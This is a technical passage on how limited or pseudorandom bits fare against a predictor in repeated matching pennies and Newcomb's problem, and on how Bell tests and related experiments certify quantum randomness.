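The binary entropy of p, H(p), measures how many bits the predictor learns about the seed. The logarithm enters the score with a minus sign, so the score rises by 2p − 1 + H(p) in total.

| Majority share p | Average winnings, 2p − 1 | Bits learned, H(p) | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.971 | 1.171 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.811 | 1.311 |
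| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.469 | 1.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rise is always at least 1, as Hubáček, Naor and Ullman show in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015). H(p) equals 2 − 2p at p = ½ and p = 1. Because the graph of H(p) curves downwards, it lies above the line 2 − 2p between those points.

After n rounds, the average score is therefore at least n − k. At least one seed is still on the list, so the logarithm is at least zero and the winnings are at least as large as the score. So the predictor wins at least n − k pennies on average, or at least 1 − k/n pennies per round.

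With a 256-bit seed and 1,000 rounds, this comes to 0.744 pennies per round. The predictor wins about 87% of the rounds and makes at most 128 wrong bets on average, which is half the worst case.

| Rounds played on a 256-bit seed | Predictor's minimum average per round | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.744 | 87.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.974 | 98.7% |

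No predictor can guarantee more than this, because the chooser can use the 256 bits directly as coin tosses for the first 256 rounds, where no predictor can expect to beat chance, and lose every round after that. A good generator does almost as well, because the remaining seeds stay evenly split until few are left. A generator with biased output lets the predictor do better, because the score rises by more than 1 whenever p is strictly between one half and 1.

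Budinich and Fortnow conclude that the n-round game has no exact equilibrium if either player has fewer than n random bits. They also consider approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than a set amount per round by switching strategy. If both players have 256 bits for 1,000 rounds, the smallest such amount is 0.744. To halve it, each player would need 628 bits.

The shortage matters less if later rounds are worth less. Suppose the first round is worth a penny and each later round is worth 1% less than the one before, so winning every round forever is worth 100 pennies. A chooser who plays 256 random rounds and is completely predictable after that loses at most 7.6 pennies. 917 bits are enough to limit the loss to a hundredth of a penny, by Budinich and Fortnow's formula.

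### Newcomb's problem played repeatedly

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser has more to lose by keeping a seed too long. Suppose the chooser uses the two-toss plan in every round and takes the tosses from a good generator with a 256-bit seed. The predictor knows the program, has unlimited computing power, and learns the choice after each round.

The chooser takes both boxes a quarter of the time, so each choice reveals about 0.811 bits, and the predictor needs about 316 rounds to identify the seed. In that time the chooser takes both boxes about 79 times and gains about $79,000 more than it would by always taking one box. From then on the predictor knows every choice in advance, and the plan costs an average of $249,750 per round, more than three times the entire earlier gain.

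The chooser can avoid this by returning to plain one-boxing well before round 316, or by drawing new true random bits for each round.

### Players with limited computing power

No bounded predictor could list 2²⁵⁶ seeds. Finding the majority without listing them also appears infeasible in general, since Budinich and Fortnow show that it requires counting the solutions to a problem for which even one solution is hard to find.

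For players whose computing time is polynomial in the number of rounds, n, near-equilibria that use few random bits exist if and only if one-way functions exist. "Few" can mean n raised to any fixed positive power below 1. For example, √n bits would be 1,000 bits for a million rounds. "Near" means that the most a player could gain per round by switching strategies eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

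If one-way functions exist, both players can use secure generators. Suppose an efficient predictor could still win an average of ε pennies per round against such a generator. In at least one round, its average winnings would be ε or more, so it would win that round with probability at least ½ + ε/2. As in the earlier argument that treats the whole game as a test, checking whether the predictor wins that round would distinguish the generator's output from random bits, here with an advantage of at least ε/2. If ε were noticeable, the generator wouldn't be secure.

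For the other direction, suppose one-way functions don't exist. Then secure generators don't exist, and by Yao's theorem, any efficient test that distinguishes a sequence from random bits can be used to predict one of its bits. Budinich and Fortnow argue that each player could use such predictions to beat an opponent with few random bits. The game is zero-sum, so the two players can't both be winning already, and at least one would gain by switching to this strategy.

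Their proof assumes that the forecaster has an edge in every round, but Yao's theorem guarantees an edge at only one position. In a more careful proof, Hubáček and colleagues let the predictor play at random, using n truly random bits, against a chooser who has at most n − 1. The record of the game is 2n bits long, but the players produced it from at most 2n − 1 random bits. Without one-way functions, an efficient program can forecast some bit of this record with a noticeable edge. Since the predictor's own moves are truly random, the edge must come from the chooser's moves. The predictor therefore plays at random until the program makes a forecast, bets on that forecast, and goes back to playing at random.

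This strategy makes a profit in only one round. Even if the forecast were certain, the predictor would win an average of 0.001 pennies per round over 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.744 for the predictor that lists every seed. If one-way functions don't exist, no near-equilibrium can use few random bits, but the theorem doesn't show that the chooser would lose heavily. Hubáček and his co-authors leave open whether an efficient predictor could then win a fixed amount per round.

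### Trading computing time for random bits

A chooser can manage with an even shorter seed if it has more computing time than the predictor. Budinich and Fortnow consider a predictor limited to nᵏ steps, for some fixed k, and a chooser that has only a multiple of log n random bits but can compute for longer.

In a game of n = 1,000,000 rounds, log₂ n is about 20, so a 60-bit seed has about n³, or 10¹⁸, possible values. A predictor limited to n² steps, or 10¹², can't try them all, but one with n³ steps or more might. The chooser therefore has to set the seed length according to how many steps the predictor can take.

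The chooser also needs a different kind of generator, which may take time exponential in the length of its seed. This is feasible because the seed is so short. Such generators exist if some problem solvable in exponential time remains exponentially hard even for circuits designed for each input size. For the full near-equilibrium, Budinich and Fortnow also assume that one-way functions exist, because the predictor uses an ordinary secure generator for its own moves.

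A secure cryptographic generator is more useful to most choosers. It doesn't require the chooser to have more computing power than the predictor, and it resists every polynomial-time predictor once the seed is long enough.

### Games that need less randomness

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman prove that every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires random play, not just matching pennies, needs new random bits in every round. If one round needs β bits of entropy, exact equilibrium over n rounds needs at least βn bits. Rock-paper-scissors needs log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits per round, so 1,000 rounds need about 1,585 bits. If a player's entropy falls short of the requirement by a fixed fraction, an opponent with unlimited computing power can profit.

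Some games that aren't zero-sum need far less randomness. Hubáček and his co-authors add two moves to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If one cooperates and the other plays heads or tails, the cooperator gets −3 and the other gets 6. If both play heads or tails, the usual payoffs apply. A player whose opponent punishes gets at most −3.

In one round of this game, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin between heads and tails. Over n rounds there is another equilibrium, in which both players cooperate until the last round and then toss a coin. If either player breaks the agreement early, the other punishes them for the rest of the game. The player who breaks it gains at most 3 and loses at least 3 from the punishment. Each player therefore needs only one random bit, however long the game is. A predictor that could read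 that bit would gain one penny in the final round.

This works because each player is afraid of losing future cooperation, and a zero-sum game has no cooperation to lose. But the threat may not be credible, since a player who punishes a cooperating player also loses 3. In the last round, players who won't carry out threats that hurt themselves will toss the coin whatever happened before. They then have nothing to threaten each other with in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round, so they need a new random bit every round.

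### Recognising play that isn't random

The predictors discussed so far have known the chooser's program. A predictor without the program must find a pattern in the chooser's moves. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia argue in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) that playing randomly is easy but recognising when an opponent isn't playing randomly can be arbitrarily hard.

Suppose the chooser plays 0101… for forty rounds. A fair coin produces this sequence with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the same as any other sequence of forty tosses, so the predictor can't detect the pattern from that probability alone. Counting 0s and 1s would expose a chooser who always plays 0, but not this one, who plays both equally often. Counting pairs would expose the alternation, since 00 and 11 never occur. Another chooser could pass that test by playing all four pairs equally often.

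A predictor can miss a pattern even if it counts blocks of every length. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) gives the sequence 011011100101… In the long run, every block of a given length occurs equally often in this sequence, yet anyone who recognises it can predict every bit. A chooser could also toss a fair coin in every second round and follow a fixed pattern in the others, so the predictor has to look for patterns in parts of the sequence too.

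A predictor that plays at random wins nothing on average, whether the chooser uses a quantum coin, a poor generator or heads every time. A poor generator costs the chooser money only if the predictor finds its pattern and bets on it.

Pavlovic and colleagues describe a universal strategy that searches for any program shorter than the sequence of moves it reproduces. Some programs never finish, so the predictor switches between them. It runs a few steps of the first, then a few steps of the first two, then of the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. The strategy can find any computable pattern, but it soon needs more computation than is feasible.

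### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff proposed a similar method in 1964 that comes with a limit on the number of errors. His predictor considers every possible program and gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that this method rules out no explanation in advance but gives simple ones more weight.

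The predictor discards programs whose output doesn't match the moves so far and uses the weights of the rest to predict the next move. Suppose three programs remain, with lengths of 4, 6 and 7 bits and weights of 8/128, 2/128 and 1/128. If the 4-bit program gives heads next and the other two give tails, the predictor gives heads a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If the coin shows tails, the predictor discards the 4-bit program, which leaves the other two with two thirds and one third of the total weight.

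The limit on errors comes from the same kind of argument as the one about halving the list. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start. If the chooser's program and seed together take K bits to write down, they have a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, which the predictor never discards. Each time the predictor gives the actual move a probability of q, the weight of the surviving programs falls to at most q times what it was. All these values of q multiplied together must therefore be at least 2⁻ᴷ. The chance of error in a round is 1 − q, which is never more than ln(1/q). Adding up the rounds gives

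total expected error ≤ K ln 2.

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this bound with an added constant to account for the choice of programming language. The bound applies to a fixed computable sequence, so the chooser's moves must not depend on the predictor's.

Suppose the chooser's program is 2,000 bits long and the seed is 256 bits. Then K is about 2,256, and the predictor's expected number of errors is at most about 1,564 plus the constant, however many rounds they play. Hiding the program therefore gives the chooser a limited number of extra wins, just as a longer seed would.

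There is no such limit against a chooser who tosses a truly random fair coin every round, because every predictor is wrong half the time. For random sources in general, Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares Solomonoff's predictor with one that knows the true odds. If the informed predictor makes only finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's. Otherwise, the number of extra errors Solomonoff's predictor makes grows at most in proportion to the square root of the informed predictor's errors.

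The guarantee is weaker if only some of the chooser's moves follow a program and the others come from a source that no program can describe, even probabilistically. The chance of error on the predictable moves still falls towards zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some patterns the total expected error on those moves has no upper limit. The total can reach almost the logarithm of the number of rounds, and for any computable pattern it grows at most slightly faster than the square of that logarithm.

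### Why no machine can run it

Solomonoff's method isn't computable, so no predictor with finite computing power can run it exactly. The method sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing their next output. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that a machine can approximate the sum from below by adding each program's weight once that program has produced the right moves. However, the machine can't determine how close its approximation is to the full sum.

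A better algorithm can't fix this. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points out that any computable predictor must make infinitely many errors on some sequences. Legg's opponent, which runs the predictor and does the opposite, produces such a sequence. A method that makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence therefore can't be computable.

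But a real chooser has to move by a deadline, which makes the predictor's task computable again. Suppose the predictor knows that the chooser's program and seed total at most 2,256 bits, and that the program produces each move within a billion steps. The predictor can list every program of up to 2,256 bits, run each for a billion steps per round, and eliminate any that miss the deadline or give the wrong move. The list has fewer than 2²²⁵⁷ programs, so if the predictor always bets with the majority of those remaining, it will be wrong at most 2,256 times. The chooser can't defeat this predictor by running it and doing the opposite, because one round of the predictor's computation takes far more than a billion steps.

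## What would show that a sequence is quantum

A chooser who wants a quantum coin usually has to buy one. It comes as a sealed box that outputs bits, which the seller says come from photons. But a dishonest seller could have filled the box's memory with a long list of bits and given the predictor a copy. The predictor could then know every outcome in advance, as it can with a pseudorandom generator whose seed it knows.

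### A recording of real quantum bits

*Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem* (Pironio, Acín and colleagues, 2009) warns that the buyer of an untrusted generator can never rule out that it is replaying a stored list. The list doesn't have to be pseudorandom, because the seller can run a real quantum generator, save its output and load it into the box. A one-terabyte drive holds eight trillion bits, enough to follow the two-toss plan four trillion times.

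Recorded bits from a quantum device have the same statistics as fresh ones because they came from the same kind of measurement. Any test accepts both with the same probability, so its advantage in telling them apart is exactly zero, however much computing power the tester has. An unbounded tester can recognise pseudorandom output because a short seed can produce only a tiny share of all long strings, but a recording has no seed to search for.

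*Quantum Random Number Generators* (Herrero-Collantes and Garcia-Escartin, 2016) distinguishes product randomness, a property of the finished string, from process randomness, a property of how the string was produced. A recording of quantum bits has product randomness, but the chooser needs a random process that takes place after the predictor has committed to a prediction.

The predictor can also run a copy of the chooser's program and supply bits from a list whenever the copy consults its quantum coin. The copy cannot tell from the bits that the coin is fake, so it acts as the real chooser would on the same tosses. By trying every possible result, the predictor can learn the odds of each choice, but not how the real coin will land. To learn that, it would have to get the same list into the real chooser's device.

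Statistical tests are still useful for catching faults. Herrero-Collantes and Garcia-Escartin note that a hardware generator can fail during operation without anyone noticing, so official recommendations call for tests at start-up and during use.

### Quantum strings compared with software and pi

Even if tests can't expose a recording, a genuine quantum device might leave some mark in its output that software doesn't. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, looked for such a mark in 50 strings of 2³² bits (about 4.3 billion) each. Ten strings came from Quantis, a commercial quantum generator, ten from a quantum device in Vienna, ten each from the programs Mathematica and Maple, and ten from the digits of pi. According to *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (2009), a longer account of the study, the researchers turned pi into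 bits by dropping every occurrence of two of the ten digits and writing each of the other eight as three bits.

Both quantum devices get their bits from faint light at a half-silvered mirror. Quantis then corrects for bias with John von Neumann's method. It takes the raw bits in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and replaces 01 with 0 and 10 with 1. If each raw bit is a 1 with the same probability p, independently of the others, then 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so 0 and 1 are equally likely in the output. The Vienna device instead adjusts itself while it runs to keep the numbers of 0s and 1s equal.

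The researchers ran five kinds of test:

- A block count checked whether every block of one to five bits occurred about equally often.
- A random walk moved up for each 1 and down for each 0, and the researchers measured the distance between its highest and lowest points.
- A "book stack" test replaced each byte with its position in a pile and then moved that byte to the top, so that frequent repeats produced small numbers.
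- An entropy test estimated the information per bit in successive stretches of the string.
- A primality test used the strings to pick trial numbers, and measured how much of each string it needed to expose 246,683 composite numbers that resemble primes.

The entropy and primality tests found no significant differences between the sources, but the other three tests did. Calude and colleagues presented the results as evidence that quantum randomness is incomputable, meaning that no program could generate the sequence even if it ran forever. They cite a proof that certain ideal quantum measurements produce such sequences, given some assumptions about physics. However, only infinite sequences can be incomputable, because a program can produce any finite string by containing a copy of it.

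*A Quantum Random Number Generator Certified by Value Indefiniteness* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2010) reports a further analysis of how well the same strings fit the even distribution that a perfect generator should have. The table gives some results from both papers. A very small p-value means that a perfect generator would almost never produce such uneven counts.

| Source | Block-count result, average | Range of random walk, average | p-value, single bits | p-value, pairs |
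|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 60,210 | 125,300 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Mathematica | 41,870 | 96,450 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Pi | 40,220 | 82,120 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Quantis | 207,200 | 211,300 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Vienna | 337,100 | 152,900 | 0.12 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

The quantum strings stood out because they were less even than the others. A fair random walk of this length has an average range of about 105,000. The software and pi strings came fairly close, while the Quantis walks had twice that range, as a slightly biased coin's would.

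Flaws in the devices therefore explain the differences better than incomputability does. Abbott and colleagues suggest that the bias in Quantis drifted over time or that successive bits weren't independent, since von Neumann's method fails in both cases. For example, if the chance of a 1 rises from 50% to 52% between the two bits of a pair, the method outputs 0 52% of the time. They also suggest that the Vienna device may have balanced its single bits in a way that made its pairs less balanced. *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018) cites a separate 2014 report of non-uniformity in Quantis.

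These flaws are too small to matter in Newcomb's problem. In strings of this length, the block count allows each block's frequency to be off by at most 0.009 percentage points, and almost all the strings stayed within that limit. The flaws also can't authenticate a device, because a forger could add the same slight unevenness to the output of a pseudorandom generator.

We can't identify a quantum sequence by a complete absence of patterns, because every long string has some. In *Quantum Randomness*, Calude (2017) gives the example that any string of nine bits contains three evenly spaced bits with the same value. In 011001100, the first, fifth and ninth bits are all 0. Calude concludes that a sequence can be random only relative to a theory used to predict it.

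With unlimited time, a tester could tell coin tosses from the output of a program. *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for doing this with two endless sequences, one from an unknown program and one from a fair coin. Like the universal strategy of Pavlovic and colleagues, the method searches through all programs. When it finds a program of L bits that reproduces the first kL bits of either sequence, it declares that sequence the computed one. For k = 11, it is wrong less than once in a thousand cases. But the search could take longer than any chooser can wait, and it wouldn't expose a recording of quantum bits, because such a recording almost certainly has no short program.

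### How a Bell test rules out a recording

A chooser can rule out a recording by giving two devices unpredictable questions. This is called a Bell test, after the physicist John Bell. The most common version is CHSH, named after the initials of its four inventors.

In each trial, devices A and B each receive a setting, 0 or 1, and each answer with a bit. The answers should match unless both settings are 1, in which case they should differ. A recording has to contain an answer for every setting that might come up. Let A's stored answers be a₀ and a₁, and let B's be b₀ and b₁. The devices then have four targets:

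- a₀ = b₀
- a₀ = b₁
- a₁ = b₀
- a₁ ≠ b₁

If the first three targets are met, all four answers are equal and the last target fails, so a recording can meet at most three of the four. The chooser scores each pair of settings by subtracting the share of trials that missed the target from the share that met it, then adds the four scores. A recording's total is at most 3 − 1 = 2. Changing the recording from trial to trial doesn't help, because an average of totals no higher than 2 is also no higher than 2.

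Entangled particles, which share a joint quantum state, can score up to 2√2, or about 2.83. They do this by meeting each target about 85% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the best recording. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Place the devices so far apart that neither can learn the other's setting before it answers.
2. Draw a random setting for each device in every trial.
3. Count every trial, including those in which a device gives no answer.
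4. Calculate the score over many trials.
5. If the score is above 2 by more than luck can explain, work out how unpredictable the answers must have been and condense them into nearly perfect random bits.

Without the third step, a device could stay silent whenever its recording had the wrong answer for the setting it received, and the remaining trials would show a high score.

### Forty-two bits from two atoms

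Pironio and colleagues ran the test with two charged ytterbium atoms in vacuum chambers about one metre apart. Attempts to entangle them rarely succeeded, so 3,016 trials took about a month.

| Settings of A and B | Target | Trials that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Match | 78.2% |
| 0 and 1 | Match | 80.8% |
| 1 and 0 | Match | 81.2% |
| 1 and 1 | Differ | 80.5% |

The score was 2.414. The researchers calculated that devices following a recording had at most a 0.077% chance of scoring that high, even if they had a memory of earlier trials.

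The score S also limits how well anyone could have predicted the answers. If no signal passes between the devices, a forecast of a trial's answers is right with probability at most 3/2 − S/4. At S = 2 this limit is 1, so the answers could all have been known in advance. At 2.414 it is about 90%, and at 2.83 about 79%. Assuming that quantum theory is correct gives a stricter limit. From the 3,016 trials, the researchers concluded with 99% confidence that the experiment had produced at least 42 new random bits.

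The conclusion depends on three assumptions: the atoms obeyed quantum theory, they didn't interact during the measurements, and the settings were independent of them. The chambers were too close together for the speed of light to rule out a signal between them, and the researchers took no active steps to block one, so they don't claim the bits would be private from the most hostile kind of manufacturer.

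The limit applies to the trials as a whole. Suppose the devices replay a recording in half the trials and measure entangled particles in the rest. If the two halves score 2 and 2.83, the average is 2.414, which is what Pironio and colleagues observed. A chooser who needs only one bit could therefore get a recorded one. Abbott and colleagues criticise Bell certification because it is statistical and doesn't certify each bit separately.

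The chooser can solve this problem with a randomness extractor, a program that combines many partly predictable bits, usually with a short random seed, into fewer bits that are almost perfectly random. Each output bit depends on many trials, so a predictor that knows the answers in half of them still can't usefully forecast the output.

### CURBy, a public quantum coin

Later experiments used photons and stations far enough apart that light couldn't carry a setting from one station to the other in time. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017) reported 256 certified bits, uniform to within 0.001. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reported 1,024 bits, uniform to within 10⁻¹². The 2018 experiment needed about 55 million trials over roughly ten minutes, with stations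 187 metres apart, according to the review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026).

NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder have since turned the method into a public service called CURBy, described in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024). A source sends entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart, a distance that light takes 0.37 microseconds to cross. Hardware generators pick the measurement settings while the photons are travelling. Each run makes 15 million trials in about a minute, and an extractor turns the results into 512 random bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded.

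CURBy doesn't require any trust in the photon source. Kavuri and colleagues list four assumptions that remain:

- Nothing travels faster than light.
- The settings are independent of the devices.
- The measurements of time and distance are accurate.
- The equipment that records the answers is honest and secure.

The service publishes a digital fingerprint of each stage and links it to records that other organisations keep. Anyone who wanted to change an old result without being detected would have to rewrite those records too.

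ICFO's *NIST and Partners Use Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory* (2025) suggests using the numbers to select jurors or audit samples. A Newcomb chooser could use them too, even though they are public, provided the trials begin after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. Most results take three and a half to five and a half minutes, so a chooser who decides an hour after the predictor has plenty of time. The main obstacle is that the experiment is down for about seven hours a day while its detectors go through a cooling cycle.

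### A remote quantum computer

Bell tests are hard to check from a distance because the client has to trust that the stations are apart. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) tested a method that a client can use over the internet. They ran it on a Quantinuum computer with 56 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits.

The client sends the server randomly generated quantum circuits, which are lists of operations on the qubits. Running a circuit and measuring the qubits produces a string of 56 bits, with some strings more likely than others. A conventional supercomputer can calculate these probabilities, but slowly. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer at the time, would have needed 100.3 seconds per circuit, while the quantum computer answered in 2.154 seconds on average. A server that answers this quickly and tends to return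 the likelier strings has probably used a quantum computer, so its answers contain fresh randomness.

The client received 30,010 strings and checked 1,522 of them on supercomputers. On a scale where a perfect quantum computer scores about 1 and unrelated strings score about 0, the checked strings scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3. A dishonest server could have simulated some circuits and run only the rest on a quantum computer. Liu and colleagues calculated that even then, at least 1,297 strings must have come from a quantum computer, which guaranteed 71,313 bits of entropy. An extractor produced 71,273 random bits from the strings.

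Unlike a Bell test, this method needs a limit on the server's computing power. The headline figure assumes a server with four times the power of Frontier and an allowed error of one in a million. The guarantee shrinks quickly as the server gets stronger:

| Server's power, in multiples of Frontier | Guaranteed entropy, as a share of the raw bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 6 | 0% |

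An unbounded predictor in control of the server could simulate every circuit, return strings it had computed in advance, and pass the test without a quantum device. The analysis also covers only servers that run each circuit honestly or simulate it with known methods. Liu and colleagues say that these and other restrictions limit immediate use in real applications.

The client generated the circuits from a 32-bit seed. A predictor that learned the seed beforehand could work out all 30,010 circuits, and a machine like Frontier could simulate them exactly in about 35 days. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) notes that the earlier protocol needed perfect randomness, and presents one that can start from weak randomness. The new protocol also withholds the instructions for the final measurement until the server has prepared its quantum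 state, which leaves much less time for a simulation.

### When the devices can predict the settings

Bell tests have the same weakness. If one device has access to the other's setting, it can fake any score. For example, if A always outputs 0 and B outputs 1 only when both settings are 1, they meet all four targets every time and score 4, more than quantum theory allows.

If the devices have access to the settings in only a fraction g of the trials and follow a recording in the rest, they can average 4g + 2(1 − g) = 2 + 2g. Access to 21% of the settings is therefore enough to fake the score of 2.414, and 41% is enough for 2.83.

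Settings from a pseudorandom generator are vulnerable to this attack, because a manufacturer who knows the program and seed can give them to the devices. Bendersky and colleagues show that unbounded devices could eventually succeed without being given either. Between trials, device A receives both sides' settings and searches for a program that reproduces them, as a predictor can do with a chooser's moves in repeated play. If the real program runs within the time limit that A allows, then from some trial onward A predicts every setting correctly and the two devices can fake any score.

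Bendersky and colleagues admit that the attack is very demanding and works only in the long run. For devices of feasible size, a secure generator with a secret seed would be good enough. The devices also have to predict a setting before they answer, so someone who breaks the generator a year later cannot change the recorded answers.

Bendersky and colleagues say the only way to escape the loophole is to draw the settings from a quantum generator, but they dislike using one quantum device to test another. A seller who supplied both the setting generators and the photon detectors could load the same list into both. Whoever chooses the settings can reduce this risk by combining bits from several unrelated sources, as Pironio and colleagues did.

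A chooser who has trustworthy random bits may not need a Bell test. Pironio and colleagues used 6,032 random bits as settings to obtain 42 new ones. They point out that the settings remain usable if nobody reveals them, and that longer experiments can produce more random bits than they use. But someone who needs two bits for a single decision could take them directly from the settings. Bell tests are more useful to a chooser whose bits are partly predictable, because some protocols can turn weak randomness into nearly perfect randomness.

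### Settings from starlight

A manufacturer would struggle to coordinate its devices with events from centuries ago around distant stars. *Astronomical random numbers for quantum foundations experiments* (Leung, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes a generator that uses such events. It points a telescope at a star or quasar (an extremely bright and distant galactic core) and outputs one bit value for photons with wavelengths above about 700 nanometres and the other for those below. The bit is ready within 20 nanoseconds. No signal travels faster than the photon, so nobody can send advance warning of its colour.

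Some settings come from stray photons from the night sky or city lights, or from detectors firing without any light. Leung and colleagues assume that the devices can exploit every such setting. Under that assumption, even with perfect entanglement, at least 79.3% of the settings on each side must come from the star or quasar. A lower score requires a higher share. An earlier test with settings from Milky Way stars scored 2.43 and 2.50, and the score of 2.43 requires a share of about 89%.

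According to Schirber's *Random Bit Stream from Cosmic Light*, that test ruled out local correlations between the particles and the settings going back 600 years. However, it didn't detect enough of the photons to rule out devices that give no output for unfavorable settings. The improved generator worked with 50 stars and 12 quasars, some billions of light years away.

### What the chooser still has to trust in 2026

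Several papers from 2026 examine how far experimenters can relax these assumptions. In self-testing, experimenters work out from the answers alone what quantum state and measurements the devices used. Earlier methods required settings that were completely independent of the devices. *Self-testing with untrusted random number generators* (2026) presents a method that needs only a weaker assumption about the source of the settings.

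*Quantum Nonlocality and Device-Independent Randomness are Robust to Noisy Signaling Channels* (2026) addresses imperfect separation between devices, such as two qubits on the same chip that may influence each other slightly. As the title indicates, the randomness can survive some leakage if the channel between the devices is noisy. This would be useful to a chooser who wants to run a Bell test in one small box instead of at two stations 110 metres apart.

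Full Bell certification is still difficult, according to the 2026 review, because experimenters have to close every loophole at once with high-quality entanglement. Methods that trust some property of the device, such as a limit on the energy of its light, are much faster, and one of them has reached 145.5 million bits per second. But a chooser who uses such a method needs a reason to believe the device has that property.

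*Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) points out that even the best Bell test needs trusted clocks and rulers, which experimenters use to establish that the stations are far enough apart. Experimenters must also assume that no common cause in the past fixed both the settings and the particles' behaviour. Physicists usually reject such a common cause because it would undermine scientific inference in general.

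A chooser inside the predictor's simulation couldn't rely on any of these safeguards. The program that runs both simulated stations has both settings, so it can show the chooser a score of 2.83 while taking every answer from a list. It can also simulate the clocks, the rulers and the starlight.

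## Whether any predictor could foresee a quantum coin

Someone simulating the chooser's whole world can decide how the coin lands. A predictor in the same world as the chooser must learn something before the toss that determines the result, or at least gives some evidence about it. Whether such information exists depends on quantum theory and on the kind of predictor.

### Computing the future and simply knowing it

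A predictor can compute its forecast from information it has when it fills the box, such as a scan of the chooser's brain and devices. In a thought experiment, we can instead stipulate that the predictor knows the future, without explaining how. The readers of *Cheating Omega* who objected that Omega must be able to foresee dice had this second kind of predictor in mind.

Quantum randomness can defeat only a predictor that computes its forecast. If the forecast matches the choice by stipulation, the two-toss plan averages $750,250 and the chooser should take the opaque box alone. Dice and pseudorandom generators do no better, so gilch's distinction between a computer algorithm and quantum hardware matters only if the predictor has to get its knowledge from some source.

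Gilch argues that no physical predictor could foresee a quantum coin on any interpretation of quantum theory. The interpretations agree on everything we can observe. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur, so nobody can name the single outcome in advance. If a physical predictor could reliably name it on another interpretation, its success would be an observable difference between that interpretation and many-worlds, which would contradict their agreement.

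This is a good argument if the interpretations agree on all observations. But some rivals to standard quantum theory make slightly different predictions, and perhaps a better theory would add information that quantum theory leaves out. *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (Colbeck and Renner, 2010) tries to rule out any such addition.

### Colbeck and Renner's theorem

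When an experimenter picks a setting and measures a particle, quantum theory gives the probability of each outcome. Colbeck and Renner ask whether any further information could improve on those probabilities. Even a hint that is right three quarters of the time would count. They require that the information be available at any time, which fits Newcomb's predictor because it needs the information before it fills the box.

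They make three assumptions:

1. Measurement outcomes follow the statistics of quantum theory.
2. Quantum theory also correctly describes the measuring process itself. For at least a short time, the particle, the instrument and their surroundings evolve together in a reversible ("unitary") way.
3. The experimenter can choose a setting that is uncorrelated with everything outside its future light cone, which is the region that a signal no faster than light could reach from it.

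They conclude that further information is useless for predicting measurements on a system in a pure state, meaning one that quantum theory describes as fully as it can. The restriction to pure states matters because a predictor could give the chooser one of two entangled particles, measure the other first in the same way, and so know what the chooser will get. As *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) points out, a system entangled with another has no pure state of its own. The chooser should therefore make sure that nobody else holds a particle entangled with the one in the coin.

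The proof starts with two maximally entangled particles, far apart. Alice measures one and Bob the other, each choosing from N settings. Alice's settings are numbered 0, 2, 4 and so on, and Bob's are numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on. Quantum theory allows measurements for which neighbouring settings nearly always give the same result, while the two ends of the chain, 0 and 2N − 1, nearly always give opposite results. Each of these 2N relations fails with probability sin²(π/4N).

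Suppose some extra information raises the chance that Alice gets a 1 at setting 0 to p. Bob's answer at setting 1 nearly always matches hers, so his chance of a 1 must be close to p. Alice's chance at setting 2 must then be close to Bob's, and so on down the chain. But the last setting has to give the opposite of Alice's first answer, so its chance of a 1 must be close to 1 − p. The gap between p and 1 − p can therefore be no larger, on average, than all the failure probabilities added together:

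2p − 1 ≤ 2N sin²(π/4N).

| Settings on each side | Chance that one relation fails | Highest average success of any forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 79.3% |
| 8 | 0.96% | 57.7% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 50.06% |

The top row shows the limit on a predictor's accuracy, about 79%, for a perfect score in an ordinary Bell test. With more measurement settings, the limit approaches 50%, so no extra information could help the predictor do much better than chance.

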